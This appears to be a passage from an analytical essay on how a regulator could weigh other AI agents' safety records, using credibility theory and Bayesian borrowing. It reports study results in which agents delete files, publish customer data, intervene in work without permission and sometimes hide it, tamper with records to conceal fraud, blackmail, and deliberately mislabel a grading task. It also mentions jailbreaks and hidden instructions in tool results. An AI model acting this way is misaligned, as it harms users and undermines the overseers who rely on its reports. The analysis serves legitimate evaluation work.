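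In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested preferences for three animals and found no transfer in either direction between the unrelated OLMo and Qwen families. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student became almost 17 percentage points better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from the Nemotron family didn't improve. A shared base model seems to make this kind of transfer much stronger, though it isn't necessary.

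The training method also affects which habits a model picks up from its training data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher model that favored cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on. So even a full copy of B's training data might not reveal which habits B's model had picked up.

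Agents can acquire dangerous habits in much the same way as a fondness for cats. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher agent to delete things. They then had it carry out safe tasks, such as listing files, and removed every record that mentioned deletion. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining records, chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs. If B had trained its agent on records from an agent like this teacher, checking the records for bad behaviour would not have been enough.

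Ordinary text can carry habits between different base models more easily than lists of numbers can. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for a business goal. They then trained student models from other base models using only the versions' correct answers to science and reasoning questions. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided harm in 52% of test scenarios when trained on the careful version's answers, and in 28% when trained on the harm-accepting version's.

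Firm B could cite this result if it had trained its model on the outputs of A's careful agent, since the model might have picked up some of that care. But when Tang and Yen used a teacher from the Mistral family, the Granite students hardly differed, and the teachers had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. B would still have to test its own model for the particular habit it claims to have copied.

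### The same model in another firm's product

Suppose B buys the model that A uses. The two agents have the same trained weights, but B's engineers have written their own harness.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for agents that write and run code. It paired 11 models with five harnesses, in 51 combinations, and gave each combination 212 tasks that contained a trap. In some tasks the user asked for something dangerous, and in others a file or search result contained the harmful instruction. Software checked whether harm had occurred, for example whether a password had reached an outside server.

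Each risky task had a harmless version, so that an agent couldn't look safe just by being incompetent. A risky task counted only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts, and the agent failed the risky task if it caused harm in any of four attempts. This standard is strict, since an agent with a 20% chance of causing harm on each attempt would fail 59% of such tasks. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks each one failed.

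| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | not tested | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 94.4 |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed 28% of the tasks in one harness and 77% in another, although it completed 96% of the matching harmless tasks in both. No harness was safest for every model, since Claude Code gave the best result for Claude Opus 4.8 and the worst for Qwen3.8-Max. A regulator therefore could not approve a harness once and assume it would make every model safer.

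Feng, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for stronger models, because with those models the same task more often led to harm in one harness but not in another. Part of the reason may be that the weakest models failed nearly every task, so the harness could make little difference. The overall failure rates fit the conclusion less well, because the gap between a model's best and worst harness was 6 to 15 percentage points for weak and strong models alike, except for GLM-5.3. Changing the model often made a bigger difference than that, which is a reason to compare developers too.

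A harness's written instructions can cause harm. The Codex harness, for example, includes the instruction to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one run, a user asked the model Kimi K3 to let anyone download a company's internal support files. The model's written reasoning noted that this would expose customers' data and included the option of pausing. It then cited the harness's instructions to work without asking for approval, and the agent published the files. In another run with the same model and harness, the reasoning contained a narrower interpretation of those instructions, and the agent stopped.

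The experiment probably overstates the danger of these products in normal use, because the researchers turned off permission checks in Claude Code and approvals in Codex, and adjusted the tasks until a small model usually fell into the traps. They also did not test shop agents. But if B has bought A's model, the shop has good reason to ask for A's safety tests to be rerun inside B's harness, with the permissions its customers will encounter. Two weeks would be enough to notice a difference as large as GLM-5.3's, but not a very rare failure.

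## Measuring how much safety behaviour varies within and between developers

A class's record helps to judge a new member only if the members behave alike. Suppose two developers, Northern and Southern, have each made ten models, and both average one leak of customer data per 10,000 conversations. All of Northern's models leak at about that rate. Nine of Southern's models never leak, and the tenth leaks once in 1,000 conversations. Northern's average is a good prediction for its eleventh model, but Southern's is not, because none of its ten models leaks at close to the average rate.

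The spread of true failure rates within a class is its between-model variance, which also determines how much weight the class's record deserves. The developer is the easiest class for an outsider to identify, so it is worth knowing whether one developer's models resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else's. A simple measure is

$$\text{developer effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance among models of the same developer}}{\text{variance among all models}}$$

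If the effect is 1, each developer's models behave identically to each other. If it is 0, they differ from each other as much as models picked from the whole industry, so knowing the developer doesn't help predict how a model behaves. With few models, the effect can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

### Two scenarios from the summer of 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested models from six developers in simulated workplaces, running each model 20 times per scenario. In the pipeline scenario, an agent doing research at an AI company has objections to an experiment. A run counts as an unauthorised intervention if the agent blocked or changed the work without permission, whether or not it told anyone. In the fraud scenario, a company founder wants to hide a suspicious payment, and the study counted runs in which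 the agent tampered with company records. Another AI model classified the transcripts.

| Developer | Model | Pipeline: unauthorised interventions in 20 runs | Fraud: record tampering in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
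| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 17 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |

In the pipeline scenario, Anthropic's five models cover most of the industry's range by themselves. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, makes this precise by comparing two quantities. Let $y_{ij}$ be the count for model $i$ of developer $j$, $\bar{y}_j$ the average for that developer's $n_j$ models, and $\bar{y}$ the average of all $N$ models from $k$ developers. Then

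$$MS_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{y}_j - \bar{y})^2}{k-1}, \qquad MS_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_i (y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j)^2}{N-k}, \qquad F = \frac{MS_{\text{between}}}{MS_{\text{within}}}$$

If the developer made no difference, F would be around 1. Lynch and colleagues don't calculate F, but their pipeline counts put the variation at 20.3 between developers and 23.6 within them, so F is about 0.86. Assigning models to developers at random would produce an F at least that large more than half the time. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most extreme model, lowers F to about 0.5. Lynch and colleagues call Grok 4.3's rate the lowest, but their figure for Opus 4.7 is lower, so either the claim or a figure may be a mistake. An error of a run or two would leave F close to 1.

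Part of the variation within developers is chance, because even identical models would get different counts in 20 runs. Chance gives each count a variance of $20p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's true rate, and this averages about 4 here. Subtracting this variance leaves a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points among models from the same developer, compared with 21 points among all 12 models. A regulator predicting a new Claude model's behaviour in this scenario would do just as well with the average for all 12 models as with the average for Anthropic's.

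In the fraud scenario, by contrast, the figure is much higher between developers (114.0) than within them (18.8). F is about 6.1, and random developer labels would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. The developer effect is 0.68, compared with −0.07 in the pipeline scenario. One developer's models differ from each other about as much in both scenarios, but the developers' averages are much further apart in the fraud scenario. A model's count in one scenario barely predicts its count in the other (the correlation is −0.14). Grok 4.3, for example, rarely intervened in the pipeline scenario but nearly always tampered with the records in the fraud scenario.

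Neither result is very secure. Three of the six developers contributed only one model each. With so few models, F would have to exceed about 4.4 in the pipeline scenario to reach the usual significance threshold, so a moderate developer effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The fraud result depends heavily on Anthropic's low counts, and Anthropic published the study. Without the Claude models, F falls to about 2, which is not significant.

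Lynch and colleagues also warn that they tuned the scenarios against some of the models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the pipeline scenario, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for the fraud scenario. Another model may have a low rate only because they didn't find the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour. They advise against ranking models on 20 runs. Tuning against one of a developer's models can also exaggerate how much it differs from that developer's other models, which would hide a real developer effect.

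### Rare and covert failures

Averages are least useful for behaviour that is common in one model and almost absent elsewhere. In the pipeline scenario, Lynch and colleagues separately counted interventions that the agent hid. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 11 in 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 had one. The other ten models had none in 200 runs.

A regulator who had tested every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro would have seen one covert intervention in 220 runs, a rate below 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 55%. Google's record would not have helped predict this, because Gemini 3.5 Flash had no covert interventions. The 220 runs came from only 11 models, so they were weak evidence about a twelfth model.

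Some models' suspicion that they were being tested may have affected these rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in five. No other developer's model did so in more than two. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and in four of the eight where it didn't, a difference too small to establish whether its suspicion caused the interventions.

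Another scenario measured whether agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission. They did so in nine of 260 runs, and no model did it more than three times. The variance of the models' counts was 0.73, and chance alone would have produced about 0.67 if all 13 models had the same true rate. The scenario therefore gives almost no information about whether the models differ. This is a problem for Firm B's regulator, who cares most about rare, serious failures, because measuring how much models differ in those would take far more than 20 runs per model.

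### The July 2026 audit

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared more models, up to 41 from 12 organisations, on two safety tests. The misalignment test gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios and counted how often it avoided blackmail or leaking information. The jailbreak test used 50 forbidden requests, each combined with three published tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

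A developer that makes only strong models might look distinctive just because its models are strong. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted for capability:

1. They scored each model's capability by averaging its results on two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA.
2. They ranked the models by safety and by capability.
3. They subtracted the part of each safety rank that the capability rank would predict.
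4. They measured how far the remaining differences lay between developers, using the 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each.

The developer accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in misalignment and 67% in jailbreak resistance. Any grouping of so few models explains some variation by chance, so Wang and colleagues corrected for that. The corrected effects were 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for jailbreak resistance, on a scale similar to that of the developer effect above. When they left out one developer at a time, the effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak resistance.

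The audit suggests that a developer's name is useful for predicting both behaviours, and more useful for refusals. But the gap between 0.34 and 0.57 probably overstates the difference, because the misalignment test was noisier and noise makes any grouping look less informative. The two halves of the misalignment test agreed at only 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the jailbreak test. As a rough correction, dividing each effect by the agreement between its test's halves gives 0.49 and 0.59, a gap less than half the size of the original.

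Wang and colleagues decline to report significance tests for these effects or to claim that the developer causes the differences. Their measure of capability covers knowledge and may miss skill as an agent. They studied only a few models from each of seven developers, and another developer might be more or less consistent.

The audit also published scores for 18 models that acted as agents with tools, and their developer effect can be calculated in the same way as for the pipeline. The table orders the results from both studies by size. The two effects from the larger set of models use ranks adjusted for capability and the others use raw scores, so only large differences between rows mean much.

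| Behaviour | Number of models | Developer effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised intervention in the pipeline | 12 | −0.07 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | 33 | 0.34 |
| Not completing harmful tasks with tools | 18 | 0.36 |
| Refusing forbidden requests despite jailbreaks | 33 | 0.57 |
| Ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results | 18 | 0.65 |
| Not tampering with records to hide fraud | 13 | 0.68 |

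Hidden instructions matter to a shop because a fraudster might put them in a complaint for the agent to read. OpenAI's six models resisted between 87% and 94% of these attacks when they gave a valid response, and Meta's three resisted between 31% and 35%. For these attacks, a developer's earlier models would be quite a good guide to its next one. They would be a less reliable guide for harmful tasks, where Meta's three models scored from 0.39 to 0.89 out of 1. However, the scoring treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weaker models can score higher because they lack the ability to complete it.

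### Refusals and unforeseen situations

The table suggests that a model's developer is a better guide to its trained refusals than to its conduct in situations it wasn't trained for. A plausible reason is that a developer knows the usual kinds of forbidden request and can train every new model to refuse them, using much the same policies and examples. It can't do that for a situation it hasn't thought of, so the model's conduct there depends on how it extends its training, which may change from one version to the next.

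Studies of ordinary chat show some of the same consistency in refusals. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports mid-2025 tests of models from ten providers on requests about subjects such as self-harm, crime and privacy. Average safety scores ranged from 52% to 86%, but OpenAI's three models scored within 2.4 percentage points of each other, and the pairs from Anthropic, Google and Mistral were each within 3 points. Amazon's three models spanned 8 points. Some of these models are different sizes of one release, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, so they may resemble each other more than a developer's next generation will. Contreras also wrote the paper to present a commercial testing tool.

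In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared successive generations of Meta's and Alibaba's models. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta's small models kept refusing a fair number of harmless requests (6.6%, then 8.6%) and almost never produced unsafe text. Alibaba's Qwen models consistently refused few harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that behaviour is steadier within families than across them. Their comparison of the two families includes so few generations that it isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, with p-values of 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers.

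There is little evidence from other tasks. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) describes existing evidence for clustering by developer as narrow. It cites a comparison of 18 models that graded programming assignments. Models from the same provider graded similarly, but full-size models did better than small ones.

One experiment by Lynch and colleagues counts against the distinction between refusals and unforeseen situations. They asked models to label whether another AI had followed its instructions, and told them the label would affect future models' training. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, apparently to protect behaviour they approved of. Four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. Anthropic presumably didn't train its models to do this, yet they behaved alike. However, every transcript showed a Claude model refusing something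 on ethical grounds, and the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. Transcripts built around another developer's values might have produced a different pattern across developers.

### How a shared failure became a difference between developers

In 2025, evidence about one developer's models seemed to apply across the industry for at least one failure. An Anthropic study put 16 models into fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers argued that the consistency across providers pointed to a more fundamental risk from such models rather than a quirk of one company.

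That was a reasonable reading of the rates, but we can't tell from them whether a difference comes from the developer or the particular model, because Nolan gives rates for only one model per developer. The scenarios also left the models little choice except to fail or cause harm, which would make different models more likely to behave the same way.

Models from different developers no longer behaved alike in the 2026 audit, which used blackmail and leaking scenarios from the same line of research. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In later work that Lynch and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate of 0% in the original scenario. The rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, so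 part of the improvement may come from the model recognising the scenario.

Once a failure is widely known, developers can train against it, and some will do so sooner or better than others. A behaviour can therefore move from the unforeseen group to the trained group within a year. A regulator who measured the variation in 2025 would need to measure it again before drawing conclusions about a 2026 model.

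### What this means for Firm B's agent

Suppose Firm B rents its model from a developer whose last four models all refused to help with obvious fraud. B could reasonably cite those models as evidence that the new one will refuse too. They would be much weaker evidence about what B's agent will do when, for example, a manager's instruction conflicts with a promise the agent has made to a customer. B needs to test its own agent to find that out, and the regulator may learn as much from how models across the industry have behaved as from how the supplier's have.

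Even the evidence on refusals needs to come from agents that can act. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models a rule against transferring more than 1,000 dollars at once or splitting a payment to get round the limit. Without tools, Meta's Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rule, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With a tool for making transfers, and under the same rule, Llama broke the rule or tried to in up to 85% of cases, and Mistral in up to 76%. Both models are old and one is small, so current models may do much better, but a refund agent still needs to be tested in a setting where it can send the money.

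### Do grades for safety practices predict behaviour?

A shop that can't test models might instead look at how responsibly their developers operate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on this. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, gave seven experts public documents and companies' survey answers. The experts graded the companies in six areas, and no company got an overall grade above C+.

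The table averages five of the six areas: risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. It leaves out the sixth, current harms, because that area already includes models' scores on safety tests, so using it to predict behaviour would be circular. On the institute's scale a B is worth 3, a C 2 and an F 0. HELM Safety is a Stanford set of tests that mostly measures how models respond to harmful requests, and its best score is 1. The last two columns are averages from the fraud and pipeline scenarios. Meta is missing because its model had no scores on these tests.

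| Company | Average practice grade | HELM Safety score | Tampered with records | Intervened in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.5 | 0.96 | 14% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 2.1 | 0.97 | 75% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 0.87 | 32% | 68% |
| xAI | 0.5 | 0.87 | 95% | 15% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.98 | not tested | not tested |
| Z.ai | 0.3 | 0.81 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 0.80 | 100% | 40% |
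| Mistral | 0.1 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |

Companies with better practices tend to have models with better scores. The rank correlation between practice grades and HELM Safety scores is 0.72, where 1 means the two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. For three other sets of tests in the index, it is 0.83, 0.59 and 0.29. With only eight companies, a correlation below about 0.74 could well be due to chance. Alibaba Cloud is the clearest exception, with an F for risk assessment and the highest HELM Safety score.

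Among the five companies that also appear in both scenarios, good practices have a rank correlation of 0.9 with not tampering with records and 0.1 with not intervening in the pipeline. This is the same division between refusals and less familiar situations, but five companies are far too few to establish it.

The grades also depend on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and can't independently check companies' claims. A low grade for B's supplier would be a good reason for the shop to ask for more test results, but a high grade wouldn't be a reason to skip them, since Google DeepMind had the third-best practices in the table and still made the model with the most covert interventions.

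## Calculating how much weight other systems' records deserve

Insurers have a standard way of combining a customer's own record with the records of similar customers. A new driver has no claims history, so the insurer starts from the average for comparable drivers and gives the driver's own record more influence as it grows. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, writes the estimate as

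$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{class rate}$$

For Firm B's agent, the own rate is the failure rate in B's tests, and the class rate is the average failure rate of comparable agents. Z, the credibility weight, is the share of the estimate that comes from the agent's own record. It ranges from 0, where the regulator judges B's agent entirely by the class rate, to 1, where the regulator ignores the class rate.

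### Deriving the credibility weight

*Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) derives Z by treating the two rates as imperfect measurements of the same quantity, here the agent's true failure rate.

1. The own rate comes from $n$ test runs, so luck affects it. Its variance is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single run. For a run that either fails or doesn't, the variance is $p(1-p)$ at a true failure rate of $p$.
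2. The class rate is off because systems differ. Its average squared error is the between-model variance, $\tau^2$.
3. To combine two measurements, one weights each by the inverse of its variance, so that the less reliable one counts for less.

This gives

$$Z = \frac{n/\sigma^2}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2} = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

When the agent has had $k$ test runs, its own record counts as much as the class does, so knowing the class is worth $k$ runs. If the systems in a class are nearly identical, $\tau^2$ is small and knowing the class is worth many runs.

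Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. Assume that each system's true failure rate is a random draw from a class distribution, and that this is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The class average is then $a/(a+b)$. After $x$ failures in $n$ runs, Bayes' theorem gives an expected failure rate of

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n} = \frac{n}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{x}{n} + \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

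which is the insurers' formula with $k = a+b$. As Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains, one can think of $a$ and $b$ as "pseudo-counts". In effect, the class adds $a$ imaginary failures and $b$ imaginary successes to the new system's test results.

### A worked example with twelve models

The pipeline results from Lynch and colleagues can illustrate the method, though they are too uncertain to rate any product. The 12 models intervened without permission in 100 of 240 runs, 20 per model, which is an average rate of 0.42. The variance of the 12 rates is 0.055. The average variance of a single run is about 0.203, so luck over 20 runs accounts for 0.203/20, or 0.010. Subtracting that leaves a between-model variance of 0.045, and

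$$k = \frac{0.203}{0.045} \approx 4.5$$

All 240 runs together therefore count for only as much as four or five runs of a new model. The best estimate of an untested model's intervention rate is 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.21, which leaves a wide range of plausible rates. If the new model then doesn't intervene in any of 20 runs, Z, the weight given to its own record, is 20/24.5, or 0.82, and the estimate falls to 0.18 × 0.42, or about 0.08.

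If the between-model variance were a tenth as large, the class would be worth about 53 runs. The table shows how much this would change the estimate.

| New model's interventions in 20 runs | Own rate | Estimate if k = 4.5 | Estimate if k = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Twelve models are too few to measure $k$ well. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro raises it from 4.5 to 11.5, and a rough 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 12. Dean notes that the formula is strictly optimal only if one knows the true variances, which nobody does in practice. Actuaries sometimes choose $k$ by judgment. The smaller it is, the faster the estimate responds to a customer's own claims and the less stable it is.

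### What Firm A's year is worth

For behaviour as common as these interventions, an afternoon of testing could give Firm B enough data to outweigh the whole class. Rare failures require more testing. If customer service agents leak data once in 10,000 conversations on average, and the standard deviation between agents is also one in 10,000, then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0001 and $\tau^2$ is 0.0001², so $k$ is 10,000. If B's agent then gets through 5,000 test conversations without a leak, Z is only a third, and the estimate is one leak in 15,000 conversations.

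That calculation assumes that the regulator has good records for many agents and so knows the class average. If it has only A's record, it knows less. A's agent and B's agent both vary around the class average, so the difference between them has a variance of $2\tau^2$, twice as much as before. A's record is therefore worth at most $k/2$ runs, however long it is. In general, $m$ thoroughly measured systems are worth

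$$\frac{m}{m+1}\,k$$

runs. In this example A's year is worth no more than 5,000 of B's conversations, about the same as B's own tests. It makes almost no difference whether A's agent handled one million conversations or ten million, because the remaining uncertainty is about how much B's agent differs from A's. A's record can't reveal that, and the regulator needs other agents' records to estimate $\tau^2$ at all.

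The class is thus most valuable for rare failures, but $\tau^2$ is also hardest to measure for those failures. For the scenario about sending out confidential information, the same calculation gives a $k$ of about 200, but the data are compatible with any value from about 10 to infinity.

The formula can also mislead when the class contains a few very bad systems. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* describes it as a linear approximation to the full Bayesian answer. The two match when leak rates across the class follow a beta distribution, but they can differ greatly for a class like Southern's, in which nine models never leak and the tenth leaks once in 1,000 conversations. For Southern, $k$ is about 1,100. After 5,000 clean conversations with a new Southern model, the formula's estimate of one leak in 55,000 is too high. The full Bayesian answer is about one in 1.3 million, because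 the bad kind of model would almost certainly have leaked by then. After a single leak in 5,000 conversations, the formula's estimate of one in 5,500 is too low. Only the bad kind of model leaks, so the right answer is one in 1,000. A regulator who suspects that a class is like Southern's should do the full Bayesian calculation.

### Adding the developer

A regulator can treat a developer's AI models as a smaller class within the industry. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, in which analysts estimated the drug's effect in each of four regions partly from its effect in the others. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*,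 argue that nearly all borrowing of outside evidence fits this framework.

With three levels (industry, developer and model), the regulator applies the credibility formula twice. It first estimates the developer's average, giving the developer's own record a weight of

$$Z_{\text{dev}} = \frac{m}{m + k_{\text{dev}}}, \qquad k_{\text{dev}} = \frac{\text{variance among one developer's models}}{\text{variance between developers}}$$

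Here $m$ is the number of earlier models from that developer, and the industry average gets the rest of the weight. The regulator then uses the result as the class rate for the new model, with a $k$ based on how much models from the same developer differ.

In the fraud scenario, the variance is about 0.047 among one developer's models and 0.121 between developers, so $k_{\text{dev}}$ is 0.39. Anthropic's five models tampered with records in 14% of runs. The industry average is about 63%, if each developer counts roughly equally. The estimate for a new, untested Anthropic model is

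$$0.928 \times 0.14 + 0.072 \times 0.635 \approx 0.18$$

with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. For a model from a developer with no record, the estimate would be 63% with a standard deviation of 40 points. Knowing the developer clearly helps, but even Anthropic's record is worth only two or three runs of the new model. The industry's record is worth less than one.

In the pipeline scenario, the estimated variance between developers is slightly below zero. Variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to treat it as zero. $Z_{\text{dev}}$ is then zero too, and the developer's own record gets no weight.

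### Exchangeability

Combining records in this way is legitimate only if the systems are exchangeable. In the FDA's explanation, this means roughly that if someone saw the results with the labels hidden, the results would not help them guess the labels. Before testing, a regulator with a list of agents' failure rates should have no reason to expect B's agent to be near the top or the bottom.

The FDA's counterexample is a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule. Doctors would expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumours have the molecule, so patients with and without it aren't exchangeable. Similarly, an agent that can pay refunds isn't exchangeable with agents that only answer questions. The FDA suggests including such known differences in the model and treating only the remaining variation as exchangeable. A regulator could, for example, adjust for capability or the power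 to pay refunds.

The assumption can still fail, for example because a new generation of models may differ systematically from the old one. Dean calls constant customer risk over time a major assumption, since young drivers improve with experience and businesses introduce safety procedures. AI models change faster than drivers do. An adjustment for capability may also be unreliable for a model more capable than any in the class, because the adjustment has to extrapolate beyond the data.

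But a small systematic difference need not matter much. In *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, the clinical trial statistician Viele (2026) points out that nobody can prove exchangeability in practice and argues that closeness matters more. Viele would rather borrow from studies with a small constant difference between them than from exchangeable studies whose results vary widely. If each generation of agents leaked slightly less often than the last, the older agents' records would still be useful.

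Selective publication is probably more dangerous. Suppose developers had published the pipeline results only for models that intervened in fewer than half of their runs. Eight of the 12 models would remain, and their average would be 0.29 instead of 0.42, making the class look safer. Because these eight resemble each other more, $k$ would rise from 4.5 to about 51, so the formula would give the biased average over ten times as much weight. A new model that intervened in 12 of 20 runs would get an estimate of 0.38 from the published results, compared with 0.57 from the full set.

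There are also few developers to learn from, so a single developer can change the result a lot. Leaving Anthropic's models out of the fraud scenario raises $k_{\text{dev}}$ from 0.39 to about 1.6 and lowers the weight on the record of a developer with one earlier model from 0.72 to 0.39.

### Discounting in advance

Drug regulators face the same uncertainty about whether outside evidence applies, and they often handle it by giving that evidence less weight. For example, children's trials tend to be small, and much larger trials have often tested the same drug in adults. The FDA accepted discounted adult results in supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the disease works similarly in children and adults. It warns that adult results counted at full weight would often overwhelm the children's results.

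Firm A's record could outweigh Firm B's in the same way. If A's agent handled a million conversations and B's handled 5,000 in testing, simply adding the two records would give B's about half a percent of the weight.

One remedy is to choose a fixed discount before seeing the new results. In Viele's example, each earlier patient counts as a quarter of a new one. At that rate, A's million conversations would still count as 250,000. For them to count as only 5,000, as in the earlier example, each would have to count as one two-hundredth of a conversation with B's agent. The FDA recommends converting any discount into an equivalent number of patients in this way, because the discount itself is hard to interpret.

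The pipeline figures illustrate the trade-off Viele describes between strong and weak borrowing. If a new model's true rate equals the class average, a 20-run test alone has a typical error of 11 percentage points. Weak borrowing ($k$ = 4.5) reduces this to 9 points, and strong borrowing ($k$ = 53) reduces it to 3. Weak borrowing still helps if the new model is 25 points from the average, but strong borrowing makes the estimate worse once the difference exceeds about 14 points. A regulator should therefore borrow heavily only if it has good reason to think the systems' true rates are close.

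### Discounting when the results conflict

A fixed discount stays the same even when new data contradict the earlier records. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems Under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) shows how this can go wrong with an engineering example. An expert expects a component to last nine weeks on average, and engineers give this opinion the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after one and two weeks. The standard method lowers the expected lifetime to 6.4 weeks and treats this estimate as more certain than the original, even though the data contradict the expert.

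The same thing happens with an AI model when $k$ is 53. If the model doesn't intervene in 20 runs, the estimate falls from 0.42 to 0.30 and its standard deviation shrinks from 0.07 to 0.05. Yet a model with a true rate of 0.30 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of not intervening in any of the 20 runs. The formula has averaged two conflicting pieces of evidence, and neither supports the resulting estimate.

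Walter and Coolen solve this problem by using a range of starting assumptions and reporting the whole range of answers. A simple version is to let $k$ vary from 4.5 to 53. The estimate for a model that intervenes in eight of 20 runs, close to the class average, is then between 0.40 and 0.41. For a model that never intervenes, it is between 0.08 and 0.30, and the width of that range is a sign to the regulator that the class may not apply.

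Another solution is to reduce the class's weight automatically when the new results conflict with it. The FDA describes a method that mixes two starting assumptions, one based on the outside data and one that expresses general ignorance. For example, a regulator could give an 80% probability to the class, with a $k$ of 53, and 20% to the class being irrelevant and every rate from 0 to 1 being equally likely. If the new model intervened in eight of 20 runs, the probability that the class applies would rise to 93%. If it never intervened, that probability would fall to about 1%, and the estimate would be 0.05 instead of the 0.30 produced by relying on the class alone.

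A cruder approach is to test whether the old and new results differ significantly, then use all the old data if they don't and none of it if they do. Viele warns that some rules linking the discount to the size of the disagreement can fail a drug that would have passed with slightly worse results. The worse results would have agreed better with the older data, which would then have counted more in the drug's favor.

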